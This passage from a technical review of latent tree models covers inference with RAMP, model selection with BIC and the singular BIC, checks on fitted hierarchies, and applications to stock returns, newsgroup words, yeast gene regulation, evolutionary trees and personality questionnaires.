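RAMP learns inference directly, whereas most models of hidden variables specify how each variable generates its children and then infer backwards from the observations. A network converts each observation into a belief about its hidden neighbour (a probability distribution over that neighbour's values). Other networks convert a belief about one hidden variable into a belief about the next. In the running example, the beliefs from C and D combine at h2, and a network converts the result into a belief about h1.

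For the Gaussian version, we can calculate what that network should learn. The information that a message provides about a variable is its precision, the inverse of a variance. C and D provide precisions of 4.26 and 0.96 about h2, which add up to 5.22. If P is this total, the precision that reaches h1 is

$$\frac{0.36\,P}{1+0.64\,P},$$

or 0.43. Adding more children to h2 would never raise it above 0.5625, because even exact knowledge of h2 leaves h1 uncertain. The correct message is therefore a nonlinear function even in a linear model, and simple addition would exaggerate the evidence. In nonlinear models this function usually has no formula, which is why RAMP uses a neural network.

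Training fits a separate model at each hidden node to account for the dependence among the groups of observed variables that the node separates. These models share networks, and the training objective is the average of the nodes' objectives, each a lower bound on a log-likelihood. Fitting only the model at h1 would not be enough, because it would extract from C and D only the information they share with A and B and ignore what C and D share with each other.

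The paper proves that the learned beliefs contain all the information in the true ones if the tree is correct, the distribution is known exactly and the networks reach the best possible value of the objective. The implementation restricts beliefs to convenient families such as Gaussians, and the paper notes that the theorem then does not apply directly. The experiments therefore have to show whether the trained networks come close to retaining all that information.

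On a linear Gaussian tree with eight observed and seven hidden variables, RAMP's estimates correlated with the true hidden values about as strongly as exact inference allows. When RAMP was trained on trees with some branches in the wrong place, accuracy fell at hidden nodes that grouped the observed variables incorrectly. Nodes with the right groups were almost unaffected, even when the branches below them had the wrong internal structure, so an approximate tree may be good enough for some purposes. On nonlinear data, RAMP was more accurate than a standard variational method that requires specifying how each variable generates its children.

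The clearest comparison uses images of a swinging pendulum. Its hidden state is an angle, which is visible in each frame, and an angular velocity, which a model can infer only from several frames. The tree is a chain with one hidden node per frame. All three methods had to represent the state with two numbers. The table gives the R² for predicting the true state from those numbers on test data.

| Method | Cosine of angle | Sine of angle | Angular velocity |
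|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Structured variational autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.19 |
| Contrastive predictive coding | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The structured autoencoder, which combines neural networks with simpler relations between the hidden variables, was slightly better at recovering the angle. Only RAMP recovered much of the velocity. The limit of two numbers matters because methods with linear dynamics usually use more dimensions to represent a nonlinear system, and the table does not show how they would do without the limit. RAMP scored 0.71 for velocity on the training data, so it missed part of the velocity even there.

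A second application models the human body as a tree of joints. RAMP received only small patches of stick-figure images, one around each labelled joint, and its hidden variables came to represent the directions of the adjoining limbs. In one image where the ankle was hidden, it inferred the position of the lower leg from the rest of the body. The tree comes from the body's layout here and from time in the pendulum application. For a questionnaire or a set of genes, an analyst would first need another method to find the tree.

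## Choosing the number of hidden variables and checking the result

Real data rarely come exactly from a tree. Adding a hidden variable nearly always improves the fit to the sample, even when the variable corresponds to nothing real, so an analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding them and a way to check the resulting tree.

The most common rule is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a fitted tree T with κ free parameters and n samples, it is

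$$\mathrm{BIC}(T) = \log p(\text{data}; T) - \frac{\kappa}{2}\log n.$$

An extra parameter raises the score only if it increases the log-likelihood by more than ½ log n, which is 2.3 for 100 samples and 4.6 for 10,000.

### Regularised Chow–Liu grouping

Ordinary Chow–Liu grouping accepts every local subtree that it builds around the internal nodes of the spanning tree. Choi and colleagues use BIC to accept only some of them:

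1. Learn a subtree around each internal node of the spanning tree and compute the BIC that would result from adding it.
2. Add the subtree with the highest score.
3. Simulate values for the new hidden nodes given the observed data, and treat these values as data when scoring the remaining subtrees.
4. Stop when no subtree raises the score, or when the tree has a chosen number of hidden nodes.

Using simulated values makes the scores approximate, but it avoids refitting the whole tree for every candidate. There are also few candidates, at most one for each internal node.

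In the running example, the algorithm starts with the chain B–A–C–D, which loses about 0.0153 units of log-likelihood per sample. Adding h1 recovers 0.0092 units, and adding h2 recovers the remaining 0.0061. Each adds one parameter. If the sample correlations equalled the true ones, adding h1 would raise the score once there were about 310 samples, and adding h2 would raise it once there were about 510. With 100 samples, the algorithm would return a tree with no hidden variables. Leaving them out would make predictions only slightly worse, but an analyst who wants to find the hidden variables may consider the rule too strict.

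### Searching over trees and numbers of states

Choi and colleagues give all hidden variables the same number of states. Zhang lets the number vary and searches for it along with the tree in *Hierarchical Latent Class Models for Cluster Analysis* (2002), which was followed by a 2004 journal article with the same title. Zhang's models are trees of discrete variables in which only the leaves are observed. They address a weakness of the latent class model, which has a single hidden variable. If two observed variables depend on each other for a reason other than that hidden variable, the model can account for this only by adding states, which an analyst may mistake for real classes.

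Those extra states add parameters. In a binary version of the running example, a single hidden variable with four states, one for each combination of h1 and h2, reproduces the observed distribution exactly. This model has 19 parameters, while the tree with two binary hidden variables has 11.

Zhang's search starts from the latent class model and changes the tree with three moves:

- Node introduction takes two neighbours of a hidden node and places a new hidden node between them and the old one.
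- Node elimination removes a hidden node that has three neighbours.
- Neighbour relocation moves a neighbour from one hidden node to another.

In the running example, a single introduction that separates A and B from the original hidden node produces the right tree.

For every candidate tree, an inner search chooses the numbers of states. It starts each hidden variable at its minimum, usually two, then tries adding one state to each variable in turn and keeps the change that gives the best score. It discards models in which a hidden variable has more states than its neighbours can use, under the bound described earlier. A hidden variable with two neighbours can now be useful. For example, if it has two states and its neighbours have four each, it limits the dependence between them, which a direct edge would not do.

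This search is slow because EM must be run separately for each number of states tried for each tree. With 100 observed variables, there are 4,950 possible ways to introduce a hidden variable in the first round alone. *Efficient learning of hierarchical latent class models* (2004) describes a faster search that ranks moves by their gain in BIC per unit of added complexity, so that a large move is not chosen merely because it adds many parameters. Even so, Choi and colleagues report that a 2008 program for learning such models had not finished after several days on data with 100 words.

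*Latent Tree Analysis* (2016) lists Chow–Liu grouping and two later methods as the common choices. The first of these, EAST, also searches for the tree with the highest BIC. Its name stands for expansion, adjustment and simplification until termination. The second, bridged islands, avoids most of the search by dividing the variables into clusters first. Mourad and colleagues describe its steps:

1. Start a cluster with the two variables that have the highest mutual information, and keep adding the variable that depends most on those already in it.
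2. After each addition, test whether one hidden variable is enough for the cluster by comparing the best model with one hidden variable to the best model with two. End the cluster when one is no longer enough, and start another with the remaining variables.
3. Give each cluster a hidden variable and choose its number of states.
4. Fill in the values of the hidden variables, join them with the Chow–Liu algorithm, and run EM once on the whole tree.

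Every hidden variable in the result has observed children, so a single pass cannot find a layer that is entirely hidden.

According to *A data-driven method for syndrome type identification and classification* (2014), EAST finds the best models for data with dozens to about 100 variables, and bridged islands finds the best models for data with hundreds to about 1,000. On the smaller data sets, bridged islands is much faster than EAST, but its models are sometimes worse. *Latent Tree Models for Hierarchical Topic Detection* (2016) also reports that EAST finds better models than Chow–Liu grouping. The comparisons behind the 2014 recommendation measured quality by BIC, which gives EAST an advantage because it maximises that score. Held-out likelihood is a fairer measure, and *Latent Tree Analysis* cites experiments in which bridged islands consistently did better on it than Chow–Liu grouping.

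Zhang warns that the search may perform poorly if no tree of this kind comes close to the process that generated the data. A high BIC means only that a tree scored better than the other trees evaluated in the search.

### Why the BIC penalty can be too large

BIC approximates the log of the marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior distribution of the parameters. In an ordinary model with a large number of samples n, only parameter settings within about 1/√n of the best one contribute much to this average. Each parameter therefore multiplies the average by a factor of order 1/√n, so d parameters reduce its log by about (d/2) log n.

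This argument fails when a model with hidden variables is larger than the data require. Suppose that two edges on a path have correlations s and t, and that the true correlation between the ends is zero. Every setting with s = 0 fits perfectly, whatever the value of t, and so does every setting with t = 0. Drton and colleagues work out the corresponding average,

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \exp(-n\,s^2t^2)\,ds\,dt \approx \frac{\sqrt\pi\,\log n}{4\sqrt n},$$

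which falls much more slowly than the 1/n that BIC assumes for two parameters. At n = 1,000 it is more than 100 times as large as the average for two ordinary parameters, where s² + t² replaces s²t². Models with this problem are called singular.

For singular models, Watanabe's theorem replaces the BIC penalty with λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. The learning coefficient λ is at most d/2 for ordinary priors, and m is a whole number, usually one. For a Gaussian star with three observed variables that are in fact independent, the method of Drton and colleagues gives λ = 3/4 for the three edges. The corresponding coefficient in BIC is 3/2, twice as large.

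Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, found the same discrepancy by simulation. They fitted a mixture of two normal distributions with three unknown parameters. When the data came from two components, the penalty grew like 1.49 log n, close to BIC's 1.5 log n. When the data came from a single normal distribution, it grew like 0.81 log n, close to the theoretical 0.75 log n.

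The right penalty therefore depends on whether the second component exists, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. Drton and Plummer address this with the singular BIC. For each model, they approximate the marginal likelihood under the assumption that the data came from a particular submodel, and repeat this for every submodel and the model itself. They average the results, giving more weight to submodels with more support from the data. These weights are themselves marginal likelihoods, so the method calculates them in order, starting with the smallest model. That model keeps its ordinary BIC, and each larger one requires only the positive solution of a quadratic equation.

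With 100 observations from the mixture example, BIC selects two components over one only if the second raises the log-likelihood by at least 4.6, while an increase of 1.8 is enough for the singular BIC.

Drton and colleagues tested BIC and the singular BIC on a Gaussian tree with five observed variables and edge correlations of 0.6, in which one observed variable was independent of the rest. They used each criterion to choose among the 34 forests that can be made by deleting edges from the tree. BIC tended to delete too many edges, even with 125 samples. With 75 samples, the singular BIC chose the correct forest more often than any other forest. On trees with 10 or 11 observed variables, the singular BIC was better for smaller samples, while BIC was marginally better for very large ones.

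A milder penalty also admits more false edges. BIC's penalty is never smaller than the singular BIC's, so when all the variables are independent, BIC identifies this at least as often as the singular BIC does. For the same reason, the singular BIC does at least as well as BIC when the correct model is the full tree, with no edges deleted.

The method also requires the learning coefficients in advance. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, object that this restricts it to few problems. Drton and colleagues supply the coefficients for Gaussian trees and forests. For discrete trees, a simpler correction is to count the effective dimension, the number of directions in which the observed distribution can change. The four-state model above has 19 parameters, but the probabilities of four binary variables have only 15 free numbers, so four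 parameters must be redundant. Zhang and Kocka (2004), in *Effective Dimensions of Hierarchical Latent Class Models*, show how to calculate the effective dimension of a large tree from those of latent class models. They also note that ordinary BIC works reasonably well in practice, so it remains a sensible first choice, although a weak edge missing from its result may still exist.

### Hidden states that add little

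A hidden variable can have many states and still account for little dependence. Shao and Liu (2026) studied this in hidden Chow–Liu trees in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*. To build one, they start with the Chow–Liu tree, replace each observed variable with a hidden one, and attach the observed variable to it as a child. This fixes the number of hidden variables, so the analyst chooses only the number of states, h.

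If a hidden variable Z with h states separates two groups of observed variables, X and Y, the groups depend on each other only through Z. Their mutual information therefore cannot exceed log₂ h bits, and doubling the number of states raises this limit by one bit. Shao and Liu trained trees on small image crops, each with 768 observed variables, and measured the mutual information at 563 such separations. From 16 to 2,048 states, each doubling added only 0.23 bits on average. At 2,048 states the limit is 11 bits, but the measured average was 3.62 bits, which is the limit for about 12 states.

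The images contain more dependence than this. A separate neural network gave an average estimate of 8.37 bits, and its method tends to underestimate. Shao and Liu suspected that training partly caused the shortfall. They prove that states with identical starting values stay identical under the usual training methods, so these states never account for any dependence. Random starting values avoid this extreme case, but some states may still end up with overlapping roles.

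They separate the possible causes with the identity

$$I(X;Y) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid X,Y) - \big[I(X;Z\mid Y) + I(Y;Z\mid X)\big].$$

The first term is large when the data as a whole are spread about equally over many states. The second is large when individual samples leave the state uncertain. The bracket measures information about Z that only one group provides, which cannot contribute to the dependence between the two groups.

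Shao and Liu used estimates of the first two terms to choose a starting tree and initial values before completing the training. This improved the log-likelihood by 9 to 12 units per image, or less than half a percent. The main experiment used one type of image, one fixed tree, and the same training schedule for every number of states, so it does not show how much of the shortfall comes from training and how much from the tree. An analyst can still use the same measurements. If most samples fall into a few states, or each sample is spread over many, the model probably has more states than it can use.

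### Checking a fitted tree

A tree-building algorithm returns a tree whatever the data. Neighbour joining, for example, adds an internal edge even when the true tree is a star with four tips. If each tip has a correlation of 0.8 with the single hidden parent, 100 samples typically produce a false internal edge of length 0.05, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95 between the two hidden variables it joins. Evidence for a hierarchy therefore has to come from further checks.

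**Held-out likelihood** is the likelihood of data that were not used to fit the tree. It is useful to compare it with the held-out likelihoods of the Chow–Liu tree and a latent class model. Held-out likelihood and BIC can favor different models. In Choi and colleagues' experiment with words from newsgroup messages, a latent class model with 16 states had the best BIC on the full data but clearly overfitted when they held out half of the messages.

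Detecting a small difference between models requires a large test set. In the running example, the true tree's advantage over the chain is 0.0153 per sample, which reaches two standard errors with about 520 held-out samples. A good result supports the predicted distribution but not the tree itself, as the star with merged hidden nodes showed.

To check whether the groupings are stable, the analyst draws rows from the data with replacement to make new data sets of the same size, repeats the whole procedure on each, and counts how often each grouping reappears. Each repetition has to include choosing the states and thresholds, or the groupings will look more stable than they are.

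These counts are easy to misread because the resampled data sets tend to repeat chance patterns in the original sample. With the single hidden parent above, no split of the four variables into pairs is correct, and each of the three possible splits would appear in a third of fresh samples. But whichever split the original sample happens to favour will reappear in about 63% of the resampled data sets on average. A grouping that appears in two thirds of the resampled data sets is therefore weak evidence for a separate hidden variable.

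**Residual dependence.** A fitted tree implies a correlation, or a table of frequencies, for every pair of observed variables. Large differences from the observed values show where variables are still dependent given the hidden ones, contrary to the tree's assumptions. Zhang says this comparison is the typical way to detect such dependence in latent class models.

The table shows the result of fitting one hidden variable to the exact correlations of the running example.

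| Pair | Actual correlation | Implied by one hidden variable |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| A, C | 0.486 | 0.52 |
| B, C | 0.432 | 0.48 |
| A, D | 0.378 | 0.43 |
| B, D | 0.336 | 0.40 |
| C, D | 0.63 | 0.30 |

The large error for C and D shows where the second hidden variable belongs. With 100 samples, the standard error of the correlation between C and D is about 0.06, so an error this large would be obvious.

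A model can pass this check and still be wrong. For discrete data, two models can agree on every pair and differ on triples, as in the example of the office photographs, so the analyst should compare some triples as well. When B had two hidden parents, a tree still reproduced every correlation by adding a hidden variable that did not exist. Even if the tree is correct, about 250 of the 4,950 pairs formed by 100 variables would fail a test at the 5% level.

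**Simulated data without a hierarchy.** The last check is to compare the result with trees built from simulated data that have no hierarchy. The analyst fits a non-hierarchical model to the real data, such as one with a single hidden variable or with several independent ones that can each affect every observed variable, and simulates many data sets of the original size from it. The analyst then runs the same tree-building procedure on each data set and records the length of the internal edges, the stability of the groupings and the gain in held-out likelihood. If the real data give values well outside the simulated range, that model is a poor explanation for the tree.

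The number of hidden variables is a poor quantity to compare when the algorithm largely fixes it in advance, as neighbour joining does. A tree that easily outperforms a model with a single hidden variable may do no better than a model in which several observed variables have two parents, so simulating from more than one alternative is worthwhile.

### Whether the data reveal the hidden variable

Even a correct tree may contain hidden variables whose values the data barely reveal. John Wentworth and David Lorell study a stricter kind of hidden variable, which they call a natural latent. For two groups of observed variables, it has to meet two conditions:

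1. Mediation: the groups are independent given the hidden variable.
2. Redundancy: each group alone provides all the information about the hidden variable that the two groups provide together.

Together, the conditions determine the hidden variable almost uniquely. Take the strictest case, where each group determines the natural latent exactly, and let Z be any other variable that makes the groups independent once its value is known. Given Z, the natural latent's value computed from the first group is independent of its value computed from the second. But these two values are always equal, so the natural latent must be constant given Z. Every mediating variable therefore contains the natural latent, and any two natural latents for the same groups contain the same information.

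A node in a latent tree meets the mediation condition by construction, but only for the groups of variables it separates. In the running example, A and B are independent of C and D given h1. C and D, which are on the same branch, still have a correlation of 0.53 given h1.

The model does not ensure redundancy. A and B together determine 86% of the variance of h1, and adding C and D raises this only to 87%. But C and D alone determine only 30%, and more children of h2 could raise this to at most 36%, the share that h2 itself determines. So h1 is part of the model that generated the data, but it is far from being a natural latent for these two groups. No variable could meet both conditions exactly here, because the groups are dependent but neither contains any quantity that the other determines exactly. It is therefore more useful to ask how nearly a hidden variable meets the conditions.

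A hidden variable with many observed children can come close to being a natural latent. In the invented photographs, suppose there are ten kinds of object, each present in 80% of office pictures and 10% of the rest. Any five of them are enough to identify the type of scene correctly in about 97% of the pictures. Two separate groups of five therefore usually give the same answer, so the scene is close to a natural latent. On real data, an analyst can test this by estimating the hidden variable from each of two groups of observed variables that it separates, and checking how well the two estimates agree.

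The checks above bear on the conjecture that natural abstractions nest hierarchically, with broad ones accounting for the dependence among narrower ones. A fitted latent tree has that shape whether or not the conjecture is true. A hierarchy would be evidence for the conjecture if it passed the checks and had hidden variables at several levels, each of which can be recovered from each of several branches alone. Variables that repeatedly needed a second parent would count against strict nesting.

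The upper levels are the hardest to test. If a broad hidden variable had a correlation of 0.6 with each narrower one, and the narrower ones were known exactly, it would take 16 of them to determine 90% of its variance. Testing redundancy at that accuracy would take two separate groups of 16. If the test fails with fewer narrower variables, the broad variable may not be a natural latent for those groups, but larger groups might still reveal it. A successful test applies only to the variables in the data, because the choice of what to measure can create or hide a hierarchy.

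## Results on real data

Real data sets almost never come with a known true tree, so researchers can't count a method's mistakes as they can in a simulation. Instead, they measure how well the learned hierarchy predicts data not used to fit it, or check whether its groups match familiar ones, such as industries or the scales of a questionnaire. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The star with merged hidden nodes predicts almost perfectly despite having the wrong hidden variables, and any method that groups correlated variables will produce some sensible groups.

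### Monthly stock returns

Choi and colleagues modelled 216 monthly returns for each of 84 companies in the S&P 100 index, covering 1990 to 2007. They treated the returns as Gaussian and used the Chow–Liu tree, which has no hidden variables, as a baseline. The figures in the 2011 journal article match those in the 2010 preprint.

| Method | Hidden variables | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
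| CLNJ | 29 | −11,990 | −12,294 |
| Neighbour joining | 45 | −12,400 | −12,747 |
| CLRG | 26 | −12,879 | −13,174 |
| Chow–Liu tree | 0 | −13,321 | −13,547 |
| Recursive grouping | 12 | −14,042 | −14,300 |

CLNJ's log-likelihood is 1,331 units higher than the Chow–Liu tree's, about six per month, and its 29 hidden variables add only 78 to the BIC penalty. Neighbour joining used more hidden variables than CLNJ but fitted less well, so the spanning tree was a useful starting point. Recursive grouping did worse than the Chow–Liu tree, which has no hidden variables. Adding a hidden variable to an existing tree cannot lower the best possible fit, but recursive grouping builds a different tree, and here it probably misplaced some companies. Choi and colleagues calculated all these figures on the months they used for fitting and held none out, so the case for better prediction depends on the BIC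 penalty.

With 84 companies, neighbour joining first produces 82 hidden variables. The final step, which merges nodes with an estimated correlation above 0.9, reduced them to 45. A different threshold would have given a different number, so the number of hidden variables is not an estimate of the number of industries.

In the CLNJ tree, related companies are close together. Judging by the companies around the hidden variables, Choi and colleagues interpret h1 as the telecom industry and h3 as technology, with Microsoft, Apple and IBM among its descendants. (The article lists T-Mobile under h1, but the ticker in the figure is T, which belongs to AT&T.) All the retail stores are children of h25, while h26 and h27 group the commercial banks. The algorithm had no information about industries, so these groups must come from the returns alone. However, Choi and colleagues do not count how many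 companies are in the right industry group. The Chow–Liu tree also links strongly correlated companies and might group them almost as well.

### Words in newsgroup posts

The second data set records which of 100 words appear in each of 16,242 newsgroup posts. Choi and colleagues added two methods to the comparison: a latent class model (the one with a single hidden variable in the table) and BIN, a greedy algorithm from 2010 for learning latent trees. They fitted every model to all the posts, then split the posts at random, refitted the models to one half and tested them on the other. The counts of hidden variables in the table come from the fit to all the posts.

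| Model | Hidden variables | BIC, all posts | BIC, training half | Log-likelihood, test half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single hidden variable | 1 | −230,925 | −117,288 | −116,884 |
| Neighbour joining | 74 | −232,257 | −116,908 | −116,011 |
| CLNJ | 74 | −232,540 | −116,987 | −116,036 |
| CLRG | 51 | −232,738 | −116,920 | −116,199 |
| BIN | 98 | −233,952 | −118,675 | −117,957 |
| Regularised CLRG | 26 | −235,229 | −118,119 | −117,652 |
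| Regularised CLNJ | 27 | −236,553 | −118,924 | −118,606 |
| Chow–Liu tree | 0 | −239,677 | −119,909 | −120,107 |
| Recursive grouping | 30 | −240,875 | −119,248 | −119,181 |

On the full data, the model with a single hidden variable had the best BIC by more than 1,300 units. The variable had 16 states, which gave the model 1,615 parameters, about four times as many as the largest tree. On the test half, the model did worse than neighbour joining, CLNJ and CLRG but better than the other five models. Neighbour joining was ahead of it by 873 units, or about 0.11 per post. The overfitting mentioned earlier shows in the model's log-likelihood, which was 4,138 units lower on the test half than on the training half. For neighbour joining, the drop was 692 units.

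On the training half, BIC ranked the same three trees above the single-variable model, in agreement with the test. The single-variable model fitted there had only 1,009 parameters, which implies ten states, so it was smaller than the one that won on the full data. It was also fitted to half as many posts. The test result therefore does not show that BIC chose the wrong model on the full data. A 16-state model fitted to all the posts might do better on new ones, but the experiment did not test this.

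Some methods gave much less stable trees than others. Recursive grouping found 30 hidden variables from all the posts but only 8 from the training half, while CLRG found 51 both times.

Choi and colleagues interpreted the tree from regularised CLRG. After inspecting the words around its 26 hidden variables, they described h5 as sports, h9 as computer technology and h13 as medicine. The sports branch includes "hockey", "league", "puck" and "season". But regularised CLRG was not one of the better predictors, scoring 768 units below the model with a single hidden variable and 1,453 below ordinary CLRG on the test half. Choi and colleagues value it for having few hidden variables, which makes it easier to interpret and faster to compute with.

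Each word has only one place in a tree, which is a limitation for words with several meanings. Choi and colleagues mention "program", which can refer to space travel or software, and "win", which can refer to sports or the Windows operating system.

The article does not compare the hidden variables with the newsgroups the posts came from, which would have checked the topics directly. It also does not compare the trees with standard topic models such as latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats each document as a mixture of topics and allows a word to belong to several. These results from 2011 therefore do not show whether latent trees find better topics than other methods, but they do show that the trees are practical to learn. CLNJ took about 25 minutes, compared with almost two and a half hours for the single-variable model. Learning the structure took less than three seconds of CLNJ's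 time, and EM took the rest.

### Gene regulation in yeast

Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA near a gene and control its activity. Biologists can easily measure gene activity, but it is harder to tell which transcription factors are active, because a cell can activate a protein it already has without making more of it. Gitter, Huang and colleagues therefore treated transcription factors as hidden variables in *Unsupervised learning of transcriptional regulatory networks via latent tree graphical models* (2016). They applied the method of Choi and colleagues to the activity of 1,035 yeast genes under 498 conditions, including heat shock, starvation and DNA damage.

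The resulting tree had 90 hidden variables. Gitter and colleagues used BIC to help choose this number, but they also merged hidden variables that were very close to a gene, using a threshold set from prior knowledge. Fifty of the hidden variables had only three neighbours, the minimum. To interpret a hidden variable, they looked at all the genes strongly correlated with it, anywhere in the tree. Hidden variable 37, for example, was directly connected to three genes but strongly correlated with 64.

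Gitter and colleagues then compared these groups with separate data on which genes each transcription factor binds. At a false discovery rate of 5%, 51 of the 90 hidden variables matched at least one factor, and 28 factors matched at least one hidden variable. The matches include Gcn4, which responds to amino acid starvation, and Hsf1, which responds to heat shock. Researchers supplied the labels after learning the tree, as with the stocks and newsgroups, but here they used a statistical test against independent data, which makes the labels more convincing than names chosen by inspection.

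For the remaining 39 hidden variables, Gitter and colleagues searched the DNA near the associated genes for shared patterns. They found patterns for 35 of them, each resembling the known binding site of a transcription factor. This evidence is weaker, because 14 of the matching factors were already in the binding data and had shown no significant overlap with these hidden variables. The overlap may have been missed because most of the binding data came from yeast in a rich growth medium, and some factors bind different genes under stress.

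The response to osmotic stress is a more specific test because biologists have studied it thoroughly. Its main regulators include Hot1, Msn2, Msn4 and Sko1. The hidden variables most active under this stress matched Msn2 and Msn4, although the activity of the genes for these two factors changed by a factor of at most 2.2. Hot1 could not have matched because the binding data did not cover it. An earlier method, which infers regulation from the activity of the regulators' own genes, predicted seven regulators for the relevant groups of genes, none of which were among these four.

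Gitter and colleagues also ran ARACNE, a widely used method without hidden variables, and its network contained only nine transcription factors. The genes for the other factors varied too little to pass the initial filter, so ARACNE could not find them. Gitter and colleagues call the comparison coarse. It illustrates the advantage of not relying on the activity of regulators' own genes, but it does not show that the latent tree's connections are more accurate.

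The evidence supports the groups of genes more than it supports the tree that joins them. One factor, Fhl1, matched nine hidden variables, and another, Sum1, matched seven. Fhl1's nine variables differ in activity under some conditions, which Gitter and colleagues interpret as different aspects of its regulation. The tree may instead have had to split up the genes that Fhl1 controls because some of them also depend on other factors. Gitter and colleagues point out that an ordinary clustering of the genes could be tested against binding data in the same way. They argue that most clustering methods cannot infer how active each regulator is, but they do not report how many factors such clusters would match.

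### Evolutionary trees

Latent trees suit the study of evolution because species descend from common ancestors. Each position in a set of aligned DNA sequences serves as one sample, and the hidden variables are the letters that the ancestors had at that position. Most of those ancestors are extinct, so researchers usually test their methods on simulated evolution. They can then measure how well a method recovers the tree, which they can't do from the stock, newsgroup and yeast results.

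Aizenbud and colleagues tested their 2021 top-down method on simulated sequences of 1,000 letters for 128 species on a balanced tree. The first division followed an edge of the true tree exactly. The method saves time on large trees, which matters because data sets have grown so much. They cite studies of over ten thousand variants of the virus that causes COVID-19, and experiments that trace the ancestry of tens of thousands of cells through deliberate changes to their DNA.

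Simulations favour the methods because the simulated sequences follow a model that the methods assume. In real genomes, some positions change much faster than others and neighbouring positions can influence each other, so 1,000 letters may contain less information than 1,000 independent samples. Languages can provide a partial check of the methods on real data, because written records document much of their history. Shiers and colleagues tested recordings of Romance languages, but the results did not single out one history.

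### Personality and other questionnaires

Psychologists usually write several questions for each trait they measure, so a questionnaire comes with an intended grouping. Dong and colleagues used three psychological data sets to test LGES, their greedy search for hierarchies in which a variable may have several parents. The largest contains 19,719 people's answers to a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. Dong and colleagues used the first five questions for each trait. The other two are a survey of burnout among 599 teachers, with 32 variables, and nine measures of multitasking from 202 people.

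They compared the learned models with models psychologists had already published, using standard measures of fit. RMSEA measures the error per degree of freedom, so lower is better, and researchers often treat values below about 0.06 as good. CFI measures the improvement over a model in which all variables are independent. Its maximum is 1, and the usual threshold for a good fit is about 0.95.

| Data | Model | RMSEA | CFI |
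|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five | LGES | 0.054 | 0.874 |
| Big Five | Published, 1993 | 0.072 | 0.767 |
| Teacher burnout | LGES | 0.067 | 0.876 |
| Teacher burnout | Published, 1994 | 0.096 | 0.753 |
| Teacher burnout | Published, 2010 | 0.072 | 0.861 |
| Multitasking | LGES | 0.068 | 0.977 |
| Multitasking | Published, 2019 | 0.087 | 0.962 |

LGES fitted better than the psychologists' models every time, although only narrowly against the 2010 burnout model. No model meets both standards for a good fit. The comparison also favours LGES because it searched for a structure that fits these data, while the psychologists had fixed their models beforehand. A test on held-out respondents would be fairer. Overfitting should be slight in the dataset with almost 20,000 respondents and 25 questions, but it could account for part of the advantage in the one with 202 people.

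On the Big Five data, the learned structure agrees closely with the design of the questionnaire. Without any information about the traits, LGES connected every question to a hidden variable that corresponds to the trait the question was meant to measure. It also gave some questions extra parents. For example, the extraversion question "I feel comfortable around people" also depends on the hidden variables that Dong and colleagues identify with agreeableness and neuroticism. These extra dependencies seem plausible, and a tree with one parent per question could not represent them.

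LGES may still work well on questionnaire answers, even though they are rarely Gaussian. In simulations with 1,000 samples, its F1 score for edges fell only from 0.82 to 0.79 when the noise was uniform instead of Gaussian. With mildly nonlinear relations it was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the next best method. Those simulations included the rank-based method RLCD, but the comparison on real data did not, so it is unclear whether LGES is also better than rank-based methods on questionnaires.

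### Exploratory hierarchical factor analysis

The agreement on the Big Five concerns individual traits, which form a single level. Qiao, Chen and Ying (2025), in *Exploratory Hierarchical Factor Analysis with an Application to Psychological Measurement*, look for several levels within one trait. Their model has a general factor that affects every question, or item, and further factors that affect smaller and smaller sets. Any two sets are either nested or separate. The factors are uncorrelated, and the covariance matrix of the items is

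$$\Sigma = \Lambda\Lambda^{T} + \Psi,$$

where Λ contains the loadings and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances.

The nested sets form a tree, but the model is more flexible than a latent tree because each item depends directly on every factor above it. In the running example, suppose that h1 and h2 both depend on a general factor, each with a correlation of 0.775, which produces their correlation of 0.6. A then has loadings of 0.70 on the general factor and 0.57 on the part of h1 that the general factor does not explain. B's loadings are 0.62 and 0.51. The ratio of the two loadings is about 1.2 for both items because they depend on the general factor only through h1. A hierarchical factor model allows these ratios to differ. The traditional method for finding such hierarchies, the Schmid–Leiman transformation, forces them to be equal, and Qiao and colleagues criticise it for this reason.

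Their algorithm works from the top down:

1. Start with the general factor and all the items.
2. For each allowed number of child factors, find the division of the items into that many groups that fits best. At this stage, each group can have several factors, which allows for any further levels below it.
3. Use a criterion similar to BIC to choose the number of child factors, which may be zero but not one.
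4. Repeat the search within each group, and stop when no factor has children.

Trying every division would take too long, so step 2 treats the loadings as continuous and adds a growing penalty whenever an item loads on factors from more than one group. The search can stop at a local optimum, so Qiao and colleagues run it from at least 100 random starting points.

They prove that, for a given number of factors, the covariance matrix determines the loadings up to sign if the true model meets certain conditions. Each factor needs at least three items, or seven if it has children, so the four variables of the running example would not be enough. Their proof that the algorithm finds the correct hierarchy in large samples requires each factor with children to have at least 2D + 3 items, where D is the number of factors below it. The proof also assumes that every search in step 2 finds the best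 division, which they acknowledge no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee.

In simulations with ten factors in four layers, the algorithm usually recovered the whole hierarchy.

| Items | Exact recovery, 500 people | Exact recovery, 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 86% | 88% |
| 54 | 95% | 99% |

It always found the second layer correctly but started making mistakes in the third. However, the simulated factors explained more than 80% of the variance of a typical item, far more than one would expect for a single question on a personality test.

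Qiao and colleagues applied their algorithm to 24 agreeableness items from a standard personality inventory, answered by 1,655 people in the United Kingdom aged 30 to 40. The inventory divides agreeableness into six facets with four items each. The algorithm again found ten factors in four layers. Six of these factors, one for each facet, have no child factors. Of the 24 items, 20 belong to the factor for their intended facet.

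| Factor without children | Items from the matching facet | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4 of 4 | one from altruism, one from sympathy |
| Altruism | 3 of 4 | none |
| Sympathy | 3 of 4 | none |
| Morality | 3 of 4 | none |
| Cooperation | 4 of 4 | one from modesty |
| Modesty | 3 of 4 | one from morality |

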